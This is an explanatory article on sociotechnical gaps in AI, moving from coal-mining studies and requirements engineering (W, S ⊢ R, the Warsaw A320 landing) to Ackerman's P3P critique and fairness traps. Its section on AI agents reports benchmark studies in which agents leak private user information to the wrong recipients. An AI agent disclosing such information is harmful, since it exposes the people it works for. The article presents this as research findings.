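# Sociotechnical gaps in AI: how mismatches between design, setting and requirements cause harm

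## What a sociotechnical gap is

A sociotechnical gap is a mismatch between what designers built a system to do, the setting where people use it and the requirements it must meet there. In artificial intelligence (AI), the usual sign is a system that passes its tests but harms people in use, although nobody can find a defect in it. The computer scientist Mark Ackerman coined the phrase "social-technical gap" in 2000, but the thinking behind it came from coal mining about half a century earlier.

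### The longwall study

In 1949 coal was Britain's chief source of power, but the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that output was not rising in step with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published an article on what the new way of mining had done to the men.

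Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug coal from a short stretch of the seam and did every task itself. The mechanised "longwall" method replaced this with one very long coal face. Management gave each man a single task and spread the tasks over three shifts, so no man or team saw the whole job. Supervisors took over the coordination the teams had once done themselves. Morale fell, the men fought and blamed one another, and resistance grew, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast's guide to the article. Managers could no longer observe the whole operation either, so they added layers of supervision.

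Trist blamed a design habit that everyone involved took for granted. Engineers chose the machinery and then designed whatever organisation it seemed to need. If this made the work worse for the men, managers expected to compensate them with better conditions or friendlier personnel policies. Trist and Bamforth came to think that it made no sense to study or design the machinery and the organisation separately. Trist treated economic performance and job satisfaction as outcomes that depend on how well people and equipment fit together, and he called the whole a socio-technical system. The term now covers any combination of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone.

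The 1951 article described only the failure, so readers could object that long faces and machines might make for bad work however it is organised. Bamforth had found a counterexample at his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners on a newly opened seam had gone back to self-regulating groups while using more machinery than before. Absence there was low, accidents were few and output was high. But the regional coal board did not want the article to mention it, saying that such groups might succeed on short faces but would never be feasible on a longwall.

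Later work in the Durham coalfield showed the board was wrong. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay sheet. On the "composite" panel, 41 men formed one team, shared one pay sheet equally, and rotated tasks and shifts by a scheme of their own.

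| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Time at the face spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Production cycles running late at the end of the coal-filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential, before allowing for differences in haulage | 67% | 95% |

The second row explains much of the rest. On the conventional panel, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and took little care over placing the roof supports, which the group after them had to move. Each group did the job it was paid for, but the panel as a whole ran late. Only 7 of the 32 percentage points came from unavoidable causes, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another.

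This comparison covers only one pair of panels, which the researchers chose as the most extreme forms of organisation they had met. Pay differed along with teamwork, so we can't tell from the figures which mattered more. The conventional panel also had worse haulage, which explains some of its lost output, though Trist and colleagues attributed part of the haulage problem to the organisation, because managers kept taking men off maintenance to rescue late cycles. Outside coal mining, weavers at a mill in Ahmedabad, India, reorganised an automatic loom shed into groups, and by Trist's account the results surpassed expectations. Trist, Higgin and colleagues noted in *Socio Technical Approach* that similar findings had emerged independently in several countries.

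Allsop and Wray found in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that group working in British mines survived both new payment systems and new technologies. Miners lost it only with full automation, which included surveillance systems that exposed the work to management. The common account that machines destroyed the miners' groups is therefore too simple. The Durham comparison also supports this conclusion, since the same cutting technology went with poor results under one organisation and good results under another, and an engineer could not have found the problem by inspecting the machine alone.

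### Design, setting and requirements

Chen and Metcalf apply the idea to AI in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a technology's performance and consequences come from the interplay of technical design and social conditions, so neither can explain them alone. They distinguish this from the truism that technology affects society. They consider technical analysis necessary for establishing whether the code works and whether the product meets its specification in laboratory conditions, but they say it cannot establish what will happen when people encounter the product outside the laboratory.

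A sociotechnical gap is a mismatch between a system's design, setting and requirements, each of which can be sound by itself. The design is what the system does and what its makers assumed when they built it. The setting is the place where it operates and the people, data, work routines and rules there. The requirements are the conditions that must hold in the world once the system is in use, whether they concern individuals, institutions or ethics.

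In an invented example, a company trains a model to read the messages patients send to their doctors and flag the urgent ones. The model is the trained component that turns a message into a score. The system is the whole product, including the cut-off above which a message counts as urgent and the screen that shows the flagged messages. The company is the developer. A group of medical practices buys the system and becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses it in a particular setting. The patients are affected persons because the output has consequences for them, though they never see it.

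Before the sale, the developer tests the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. This one has 1,000 old messages, half of them urgent. The model flags 450 of the 500 urgent messages and misses the other 50, which are called false negatives. It also wrongly flags 50 of the 500 harmless messages, which are called false positives. The developer truthfully tells its customers that nine in ten flags are correct.

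The practices receive 1,000 messages a day, ten of them urgent. The base rate, which is the share of cases that have the condition, is therefore 1%, compared with 50% on the benchmark. The model's error rates are the same as on the benchmark, so it flags nine of the ten urgent messages and 99 of the 990 others. The nurses get 108 flagged messages a day, of which only one in twelve is urgent. They have time to ring 36 patients a day and ring them in order of arrival, so on average they reach three of the nine urgent patients who were flagged. The other six have to wait, and the patient whose urgent message the model missed is not on the list. Before the system was introduced, receptionists skimmed every message and took the alarming ones to a nurse, but they stopped because the software does that now.

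It is hard to fault anyone. The model performs as its developer promised. Calling patients in order of arrival is fair, and it worked well while the list was short. Any doctor would endorse the requirement that patients with urgent symptoms get a call the same day. Yet changing any one of the design, the setting or the requirement would remove most of the harm. With enough nurses to call all 108 patients, the same model would be useful. If the practices wanted only a rough sorting of routine mail, and the receptionists kept skimming the messages, the same errors would hardly matter. The developer could also have had the system rank messages by score, so that the nurses started with the most likely emergencies.

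Because several parties could prevent the harm, each can reasonably assume that another will. Chen and Metcalf hold developers, deployers and regulators accountable for how a machine fits into the life around it, and reject the view that developers' responsibility ends at deployment. Their position concerns who ought to be responsible and does not settle how to divide the work. The coal case also shows that diagnosing a problem does not necessarily fix it. In Chen and Metcalf's retelling, a mine owner hires the Tavistock researchers, whose insight helps to repair the damage. But by Trist's own account, coal boards twice stopped the research, and it had a negligible effect on industrial practice in the 1950s.

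### Misuse, faults and intended harm

Writers on AI policy use "sociotechnical" loosely, sometimes with no definition at all, and the related term "sociotechnical harm" covers more than gaps. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five groups:

- representational harms, such as depictions that rank some communities below others;
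- allocative harms, where a system distributes resources unfairly;
- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups of people;
- interpersonal harms;
- harms to social systems, such as the entrenchment of inequality.

The coded literature includes online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent. Someone who stalks a former partner through an app gets what he wanted from it. The harm is both social and technical, but calling it a gap would make it less clear who has to act.

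Deliberate misuse means that someone knowingly uses a system for a purpose that its developer and deployer forbid. If a clerk at the medical practices searches the flagged messages for a neighbour's illness, the remedy is access controls and discipline, and the problem has little to do with how well the model fits the clinic. A borderline case is a patient who has noticed that the words "chest pain" bring a quick call and types them to get a repeat prescription. One patient doing this is misusing the system, but when several hundred do it, their behaviour is part of the setting the system has to work in. The designers assumed that people would describe their symptoms candidly even when their descriptions decided their place in the queue, and they could have foreseen that some would not.

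A plain technical fault is a failure of the system at its own task, and it appears in any setting. If an update cuts off the last line of every message, for example, the system will miss emergencies in every practice that installs it, and the developer has to repair it. One way to tell a fault from a gap is to imagine the system in the conditions its makers designed it for, where a fault would persist and a gap would disappear. This check gives no clear answer when the model misses urgent messages written in Polish. That is a fault if the developer promised to handle whatever patients write, but a gap if the developer promised only English and the practices serve a district with many Polish speakers. The patient waits just as long in both cases, and a developer can turn faults into gaps on paper by describing the task more narrowly, so calling a failure a gap should not by itself clear the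 developer of blame.

Some harms are intended. If an insurer tunes a model to reject valid claims, hoping that claimants will give up, the design suits both its setting and the insurer's purposes. Better testing won't remedy the harm, because the insurer is unwilling to fix it. A real borderline case dates from 1958, when the Tavistock researchers submitted their Durham results to the National Coal Board. By Trist's summary, composite working there had halved accidents, sickness and absence, and had raised output by 25% over a comparison face. The Board did not dispute the results, but it was closing uneconomic pits while trying to keep the union's cooperation, and it was unwilling to encourage anything that might upset that balance. Nothing in Trist's account suggests that the Board wanted more accidents. But once those in charge have the evidence and change nothing, they have accepted the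 harm, and they answer for it differently from people who never knew.

In AI, the mismatch can arise from the quantity a model predicts, from its use in a hospital or population its developers didn't have in mind, or from how people act on its advice and supervise it. It can also arise when ethical requirements conflict, or when general-purpose models are released to the public before anyone has decided what they are for.

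## How design, setting and requirements fit together

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must achieve, and it has an exact way to write down how design, setting and requirements depend on one another. The software engineer Michael Jackson presented the idea in 1995 in "The World and the Machine". He and Pamela Zave developed it into a full framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). It fits on one line:

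W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions, which are beliefs about the setting that the design relies on and that the system cannot make true. S is the specification, which describes how the system must behave. R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S.

### What each letter covers

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, used the example of a lift. The requirement is that when someone presses a button, the lift comes to that floor. It does not mention a computer, because the passenger has no interest in one. Zave, looking back on their joint work, wrote that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

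The computer moves the lift car indirectly, by setting the direction of the motor and switching it on and off. It can also read a sensor at each floor. The specification covers only these actions: set the direction to up, switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the right floor, and switch the motor off. A programmer could therefore implement it without having seen a lift.

The domain assumptions connect the switches to the car. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. It stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, close enough for people to step out safely. But suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches. It now stops almost four inches too high and someone trips, even though the computer has followed its specification exactly.

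Jackson insisted that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the setting. If an engineer has to assume that nobody overloads the car to complete the argument, that assumption belongs in W, where other people can question it. Jackson also wanted W to describe the setting as it will be after installation, and he warned that the effect of a new system on human habits and skills is notoriously hard to predict. An engineer who visited the invented medical practices before the sale would have correctly noted that receptionists skim every message, but this would have stopped being true once the software arrived.

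### Three ways the argument fails

If R follows from W and S, R can fail only if the setting differs from the assumptions in W or the system departs from its specification, S. People can be harmed even when R is met, because R was the wrong requirement or left something out. Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University list much the same failures in *Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 lecture from Machine Learning in Production.

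- W is false in the setting. A driver-assistance system may rely on the assumption that force on the steering wheel comes from the driver's hands. Kang and Kästner show a news report of a car in which police reportedly found a weight of the kind that drivers use to fool such a system.
- The system does not meet S. Jackson's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures he put down to relatively straightforward programming errors.
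- R is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the medical practices ask that every patient with urgent symptoms get a call the same day, and forget to ask that everyone else get an answer within a week. The system could meet that requirement perfectly while a routine request for a prescription waits a month.

A sociotechnical gap is a failure of W or R, while a failure to meet S is a technical fault. Testers who compare a system with its specification can find only technical faults. Kang and Kästner cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in the code, and most to poor understanding of requirements or poor usability. The investigation covered conventional software, in which S is at least written down.

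### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. Teachers of software engineering often use the accident to illustrate a false domain assumption. Daniel Jackson's *why is software so hard?* (2007) gives the shortest version. The designers wanted reverse thrust disabled exactly when the aircraft was in the air, so the software disabled it whenever the wheels were not turning. On the wet runway the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without gripping, so the wheels did not turn although the aircraft had landed.

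He marked this version as simplified. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the full version, which involves two braking devices that are dangerous in the air and activate under different conditions. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards.

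| | At Warsaw | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| R | Pilots can use spoilers and reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and never in the air | Not for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched |
| S | Reversers deploy only when a load of at least 6,300 kg compresses the shock absorber on each main landing gear. Spoilers extend on the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots | Yes |
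| W | An aircraft that has landed presses down that hard on both sides, or at least spins its wheels that fast | No |

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in fast to keep a margin of safety. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left one touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that between the two touchdowns, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left about 9.3 tonnes on the ground, less than the 12.6 needed to compress both shock absorbers. The tyres were aquaplaning, so the wheels could not meet the other condition for the spoilers either. By the time the left gear took its load, 1,275 metres of runway remained, and the aircraft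 left the end of it at 72 knots.

The Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable. Its logic satisfied the half of R that rules out deployment in the air, at the expense of the half about being on the ground. The crew could not override it, and the Commission recommended that Airbus look into allowing emergency use regardless of the sensor readings. One could therefore also call R incomplete because it did not include a pilot's power to overrule the logic, so the accident fits two of the three failures, depending on how one writes R.

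The manuals contained part of W. For landings in wind shear, Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots to the approach speed, while Lufthansa's allowed 20. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work up to 23 knots above normal, which left a margin of eight knots under the manufacturer's rule and three under the airline's. So the developer and the deployer relied on different assumptions about the same aircraft. The crew exceeded both allowances, flying about 29 knots too fast shortly before touchdown, and the tailwind was above the 10-knot limit.

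The Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, and said that the aircraft's design and gaps in the operations manual had affected what the crew did. The classroom version leaves this out, which makes the software seem a bigger factor than the investigators thought it was.

### What machine learning changes

Investigators at Warsaw could look up the figure of 6,300 kg and see what the designers had assumed, but a trained model has no such line. Its developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match them, so S is learned and seldom written down. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) described machine learning models as lacking both requirements and design specifications. Challa, Niu and Johnson, in *Faulty Requirements Made Valuable*, pointed out that engineers' usual checks, such as inspecting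 a document for ambiguous wording, apply less well when data replaces the document. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), in *Requirements and Risks*, treated the trained model itself as a specification. On that view, a computer can run the model correctly and still give a wrong result because the model was the wrong specification.

In machine learning, the assumptions about the setting (W) are hidden in the training data. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans. They compared scans of infected patients with a common collection of scans that all came from children, and the models learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting the disease. The developers had assumed that the two sets of scans differed only in the disease, but they never had to write this down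 because it was implicit in the data. Testing on scans from the same two collections would not have exposed the mistake, because the models could still get the right answers by telling adults from children.

A trained model makes mistakes, so S can specify only an error rate, and W then has to include the base rate. The triage model in the medical practices met its specification, but the developer's promise about correct flags also relied on the assumption that half of all messages are urgent.

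The assumptions in W may be true at first and later become false. The physical conditions in a lift shaft change slowly, but Kang and Kästner list several ways in which the setting of a machine learning system shifts. People's preferences change. Adversaries deliberately break assumptions, for example by tampering with stop signs so that a car misreads them. A system can also change its own setting through a feedback loop. For example, when police patrol where a model sends them, they record more crime there, and those records are used to build the next version of the model.

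Developers who build on a large language model write part of S down again, as instructions in ordinary language. But they cannot deduce from these instructions how the model will behave, and a model released for any purpose has no definite R. Researchers have not settled on a remedy. *From Failure to Alignment*, an August 2026 conference paper, proposes a framework called REAL on the grounds that engineers still need a systematic process for reasoning about the requirements of machine learning systems.

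Someone familiar with the setting has to help work out the requirements. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published studies, concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. A nurse, for example, could have told the triage developer that half of all messages are never urgent. Kästner warns in the textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* that developers drawn by interesting technology may fail to step back and ask what problem they are solving. If they don't ask, they also won't consult people who know the setting, such as the nurse.

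### Individual, institutional and ethical requirements

Jackson considered only requirements that an engineer can state precisely, and his examples are mostly things like lifts, theatre seats and telephones. AI systems that affect people must meet a wider range of conditions, which fall into three kinds.

Under individual requirements, the person who uses the output or lives with its consequences must be able to understand it, rely on it and contest it. In the medical practices, a nurse should be able to see which words led to a flag, and a patient who thinks the system has misclassified her message should be able to have a person read it. Whether people can rely on the output depends on what happens outside the computer. *Engineering and Software Engineering* makes this point about radiotherapy, which it judges by whether patients receive the prescribed dose at the prescribed place and whether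 staff ever confuse one patient with another.

Institutional requirements concern the legal duties, staffing and ways of working of the organisation around the system. Kang and Kästner quote a complaint that IBM's Watson recommended some medical treatments that were not available in the area and some that did not fit the local institution's protocols. Such advice may be medically sound but still useless to the doctor who gets it. The invented practices overlooked one institutional requirement, staffing.

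Ethical requirements concern how a system may treat people, even when it is useful and lawful. Fairness could mean that patients who write in Polish wait no longer than others with the same symptoms. Proportionality means intruding no more than the purpose justifies, so a practice that only wants to sort today's messages should not have the software read ten years of family history. Dignity might require that nobody learn from an automatic reply that they may have cancer.

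Some requirements (R) are harder to specify than a lift that comes when someone presses the button. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, separate two difficulties. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but developers have yet to learn it. Under normative indeterminacy, there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. For example, a developer can find out how quickly doctors want a patient with chest pain to get a call. But research cannot reveal how much longer a healthy patient may fairly wait so that a sick one waits less, if the people concerned have never settled it. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot remove this vagueness, and they want developers to give the people affected a way to object. A separate problem is that people may hold firm but conflicting views on R.

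### The objection from hindsight

After any harm, a critic can easily find an assumption that turned out to be false or think up a requirement that the system failed to meet. If that were enough to identify a gap, "gap" would mean the same thing as "harm".

Leyman calculated that the aircraft at Warsaw needed about 3,160 metres to stop, on a runway of about 2,800. It would have needed 2,745 metres without the delay to the spoilers and brakes, about 2,700 at an approach speed within the airline's limit, and about 2,350 without aquaplaning. Any one of these changes would have kept it on the runway, so an investigator could blame the logic, the pilots or the rain. "One could use these figures to justify almost any scenario that one wished," Leyman wrote, and he thought it unproductive to look for a single cause.

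The best reply is to apply the term only when W and R were stated before the system went into use, so that anyone can compare what was stated with what happened. By this rule, the tailwind at Warsaw counts, because the manual had set a 10-knot limit before the flight. The lack of an emergency override does not count, because the Commission proposed one only afterwards and cited no earlier requirement for it.

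This works only if the wording is exact. Jackson wanted engineers to tie every basic term to something people can reliably observe, so that others can show that a claim is false and its author cannot fall back on "it all depends on what you mean". His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was on in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thought the lack of an explicit definition of "shut" made this mistake easy to make.

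But the condition is too strict because it counts only written assumptions. Jackson accepted that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so no list of assumptions is ever complete, and the most harmful ones may be those nobody thought to write down. The Covid developers probably would not have written "our healthy patients are not all children", so under the strict rule their failure would not be a gap, although it is a clear example of one. A looser rule would also count an unwritten assumption if someone can show that the design depended on it, for instance by running the Covid models on scans of healthy adults. That seems more sensible, but it again allows some hindsight, because people usually think of such a check only after something has gone wrong.

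The condition is also easier to meet when a developer writes down fewer requirements, and it doesn't specify who writes R. The patients in the invented practices never saw the contract. If the contract doesn't mention people who write in Polish, one of them can wait all day with chest pain without anyone having broken a stated requirement.

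## Why gaps arise: technical limits and lost context

The literature offers two competing explanations for sociotechnical gaps. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) argued that designers know what software must do to fit social life but cannot build it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that designers leave out the setting to make a problem programmable, and so lose facts the outcome depends on. The cause of a gap affects how soon it can be closed. A company that overlooked Polish speakers when it wrote its contract can add them tomorrow, but a company without the technology to read Polish has to wait until that technology is available.

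### Ackerman's argument

CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people work together through computers and builds software for them. Ackerman's argument about it has four premises:

1. People handle social life in fine detail, change roles without announcing it, and often leave it unclear which role they are in.
2. Software that supports social life needs the same qualities.
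3. Nobody knows how to build such software.
4. Designers are well aware of all this, so teaching them more about society will not solve the problem.

He concluded that the gap is likely to last and that designers should plan around it.

The first premise came from years of field studies. Researchers had found, for instance, that much office work consists of handling exceptions and that people with hidden or conflicting goals resist stating them.

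The fourth premise was newer. Until the late 1990s, CSCW articles commonly blamed designers for not understanding the social world, an explanation Ackerman thought was out of date. His own system for sharing expertise, Answer Garden, originally separated people who asked questions from experts who answered them. Everyone knows about some things and asks about others, so the 1996 version let the same person do both. Designers now understood the social world better, but their systems were still much more rigid than the people using them. The premise is weaker for an ordinary software company, because these designers were researchers in a field full of social scientists, and Ackerman acknowledged that commercial systems sacrifice some of the field's findings.

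### The P3P privacy standard

Ackerman's main example was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium was developing. Under P3P, a website sends the browser a machine-readable statement of who runs the site and what it does with personal data. The browser compares this with preferences the user has set in advance. If they match, the user continues without interruption. Otherwise, the browser can warn the user or leave the site. The designers also wanted browsers to hand over personal data automatically after the site and user reached an agreement, but they dropped this from the first version, partly because nobody was confident of doing it well.

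The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people decide what to reveal based on who is asking and how they want that person to see them. A browser that imitated this would need a setting for every combination of fact and recipient, so someone with 50 private facts who deals with 200 people and companies would have 10,000 settings to fill in. P3P also described data practices along eight dimensions, and its developers had dropped others, such as how long a site keeps the data, because they considered them nearly intractable.

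An obvious shortcut is to put recipients into groups. For example, a professor might hide his home telephone number from students and show it to colleagues. If a gifted undergraduate then needed to ring him for advice, he would normally give her the number, but in the software he would have to make an exception or move her to another group. People would also disagree about what the groups should be.

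Ackerman identified three deficits in P3P:

- Systems lack nuance. People draw fine distinctions from context and shared history, which software either doesn't know or reduces to a few categories.
- Systems lack flexibility. People slip from one role to another, while software makes them switch explicitly.
- Systems lack ambiguity. People often leave open which role they are playing or how much a disclosure matters, but software has to be in a definite state.

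### New technology, adaptation and approximations

Ackerman considered the objection that better technology will close the gap. Some people hoped that neural networks would learn to be as flexible as humans, and he admitted that he could not rule this out. But researchers had been trying to bridge the gap for at least 20 years, so he proposed treating it as permanent until someone proved otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists without showing that they are wrong, and a working system would refute the assumption that the gap is permanent.

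Another objection is that people will adapt. The strict version is that people ought to become more predictable to suit the machine. Ackerman rejected this because his field exists to spare users from having to do so. The milder version is that people and tools gradually adjust to each other, as when navigators adopted the Mercator projection because it simplified their calculations. Ackerman agreed that this would happen but did not want to leave it to chance, since people stop noticing technologies they have adapted to. He used the critic Neil Postman's example of numerical grades for student papers, which began at Cambridge in 1792 and now seem so natural that few people question them.

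In the meantime, Ackerman recommended "first-order approximations", a term he took from fluid dynamics. They are workable solutions to part of a problem, with known trade-offs. He described four kinds:

- A system can meet only some social needs and still be useful, as email does.
- Designers can add a channel for conversation. People using a shared drawing program with a chat window can settle whose line to keep, and the software needs no rule for it.
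- A new mechanism can replace a social one. A deliberately blurred video link shows that a colleague is in the room without showing what she is doing.
- Software can advise people and leave the action to them.

For P3P, Ackerman and Lorrie Cranor proposed advisory "privacy critics", small programs that warn the user, for example, that other people have complained about a site or that the details it requests would together identify her. She can ignore them or turn them off. The programs don't need a full model of her preferences because she judges the nuances herself. In the invented medical practices, a similar approximation would be to mark messages as possibly urgent while the receptionists went on reading them all, though this would save less work.

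### AI agents and personal information

Large language models are neural networks, and they contain far more information about social life than any software Ackerman could have used. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict 555 ratings. Each was the average score Americans gave to the appropriateness of an everyday act, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them. The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as rating reading in church 2.7 out of 9 when people rated it 6.4. Still, it is no longer plausible that computers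 simply lack the background knowledge.

Acting on that knowledge is harder. Many researchers test this using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it respects the norms of the context the information came from. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may belong in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. Early results were poor. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

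More recent tests involve agents, language models that can operate other software, such as email and calendars, on a user's behalf. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task included items the agent had to pass on and others it had to withhold. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini completed more tasks.

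*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks. Leakage ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the agent software used with it. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the figures themselves, none of which measures how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios in which other models had failed.

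### Which deficits remain

Of Ackerman's three deficits, flexibility has improved most. Users no longer have to sort their contacts into groups, because they can tell an agent in a sentence what to send and to whom. The agent now has to do the explicit switching that P3P required of users, and it does this better when it writes the switch down. When Goel and Gurevych told three agents to write down who the recipient was and what was appropriate for that person before composing a message, leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the agents attempted, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

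Models handle nuance unreliably, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they should have protected, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. So the agents were better at protecting facts that nearly everyone considers sensitive than facts that are sensitive only in front of a particular person. Results also varied between attempts. When each agent repeated every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

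Memory makes nuance harder, because an agent that remembers more has more information to withhold. In *HEAMS* (2026), models without memory leaked 1.2% of the facts they should have withheld, while models given the full history leaked about 51%. But the models without memory were helpful in only a third of the tasks. A policy of recalling only what was necessary reduced one memory system's leaks from 35.3% to 16.7%, but also reduced the share of tasks in which it was helpful from 74.9% to 70.1%.

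Training can help too. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. But training for other purposes can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer sensitive details where they don't belong, such as a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application.

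Ambiguity is the deficit with the least evidence of progress. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy, so neither fixed rules nor preferences set in advance will settle every case. Benchmark scoring can be debatable too. In one of Goel and Gurevych's trials, a user who was going out asked the agent to check the to-do list and message Nora "with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all 12 items. The scorers counted the vet and dry-cleaner items among the leaks, but a human assistant might have read the request the same way.

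Most tests leave out disclosures that people would disagree about. Guo and colleagues asked a language model to judge each disclosure from the viewpoint of three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They counted a fact as protected only if all three objected. This makes the scoring fairer, but an agent could get a perfect score by handling only the clear cases.

The closest modern counterpart to the P3P browser is a "permission assistant", which learns from a user's past decisions what data an agent may share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study with 205 participants, such an assistant predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions. An assistant that acted only on high-confidence predictions and otherwise asked the user would be a first-order approximation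 in Ackerman's sense, with a known error rate.

Ackerman's third premise is therefore much weaker than it was in 2000. Among the agents that completed more than three quarters of Goel and Gurevych's tasks, leakage on attempted tasks ranged from 14% to 98%. A limit common to all computers can't explain such a difference. Another of their experiments suggests that lost context may also play a part. A second model filtered private details out of the agents' drafts without knowing what the task was. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the researchers' design gave the filter no context and it deleted things the recipient needed.

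### The five traps

Computer scientists learn early to practise abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that this practice creates gaps in research on fair machine learning because it loses context. They treat fairness as a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and of the people in it, whereas researchers draw the boundary of their system around the model and its data. Whatever lies outside that boundary still affects how the court treats people, so a fairness guarantee that holds inside it may fail in the courtroom. The paper describes five resulting traps, illustrated mostly with tools that estimate whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear in court.

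The framing trap is failing to model the entire system in which fairness has to hold. The developer of a tool that recommends which defendants to detain may guarantee that, at certain cut-offs, any difference in how it treats racial groups will stay within a stated amount. But judges follow the recommendations inconsistently. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 300 out of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. The judge releases 120 of the 300 in one group and 30 in the other, so she detains 18% of the first group and 27% of the second. The developer, who checked only the recommendations, would still report no disparity. Selbst and colleagues add that the guarantee may fail even if the judge isn't biased, because each time she departs from the tool she is in effect using a different cut-off.

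The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions don't hold. Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse especially tempting because predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee all look like the same task of sorting cases into two classes. Building one court's practices into a tool avoids the framing trap but makes the tool less portable, perhaps even to another court with different concerns about fairness.

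The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but firing the same woman for another reason can be legal, and a formula that counts outcomes can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have turned an American guideline, the "80% rule" on hiring rates, into a measure of discrimination. In law, the rule is only the first step of an inquiry, and the later steps are to establish whether the employer's test relates to the job and whether a less discriminatory test would work as well. Fairness measures can also conflict, and mathematics can't determine which one to use.

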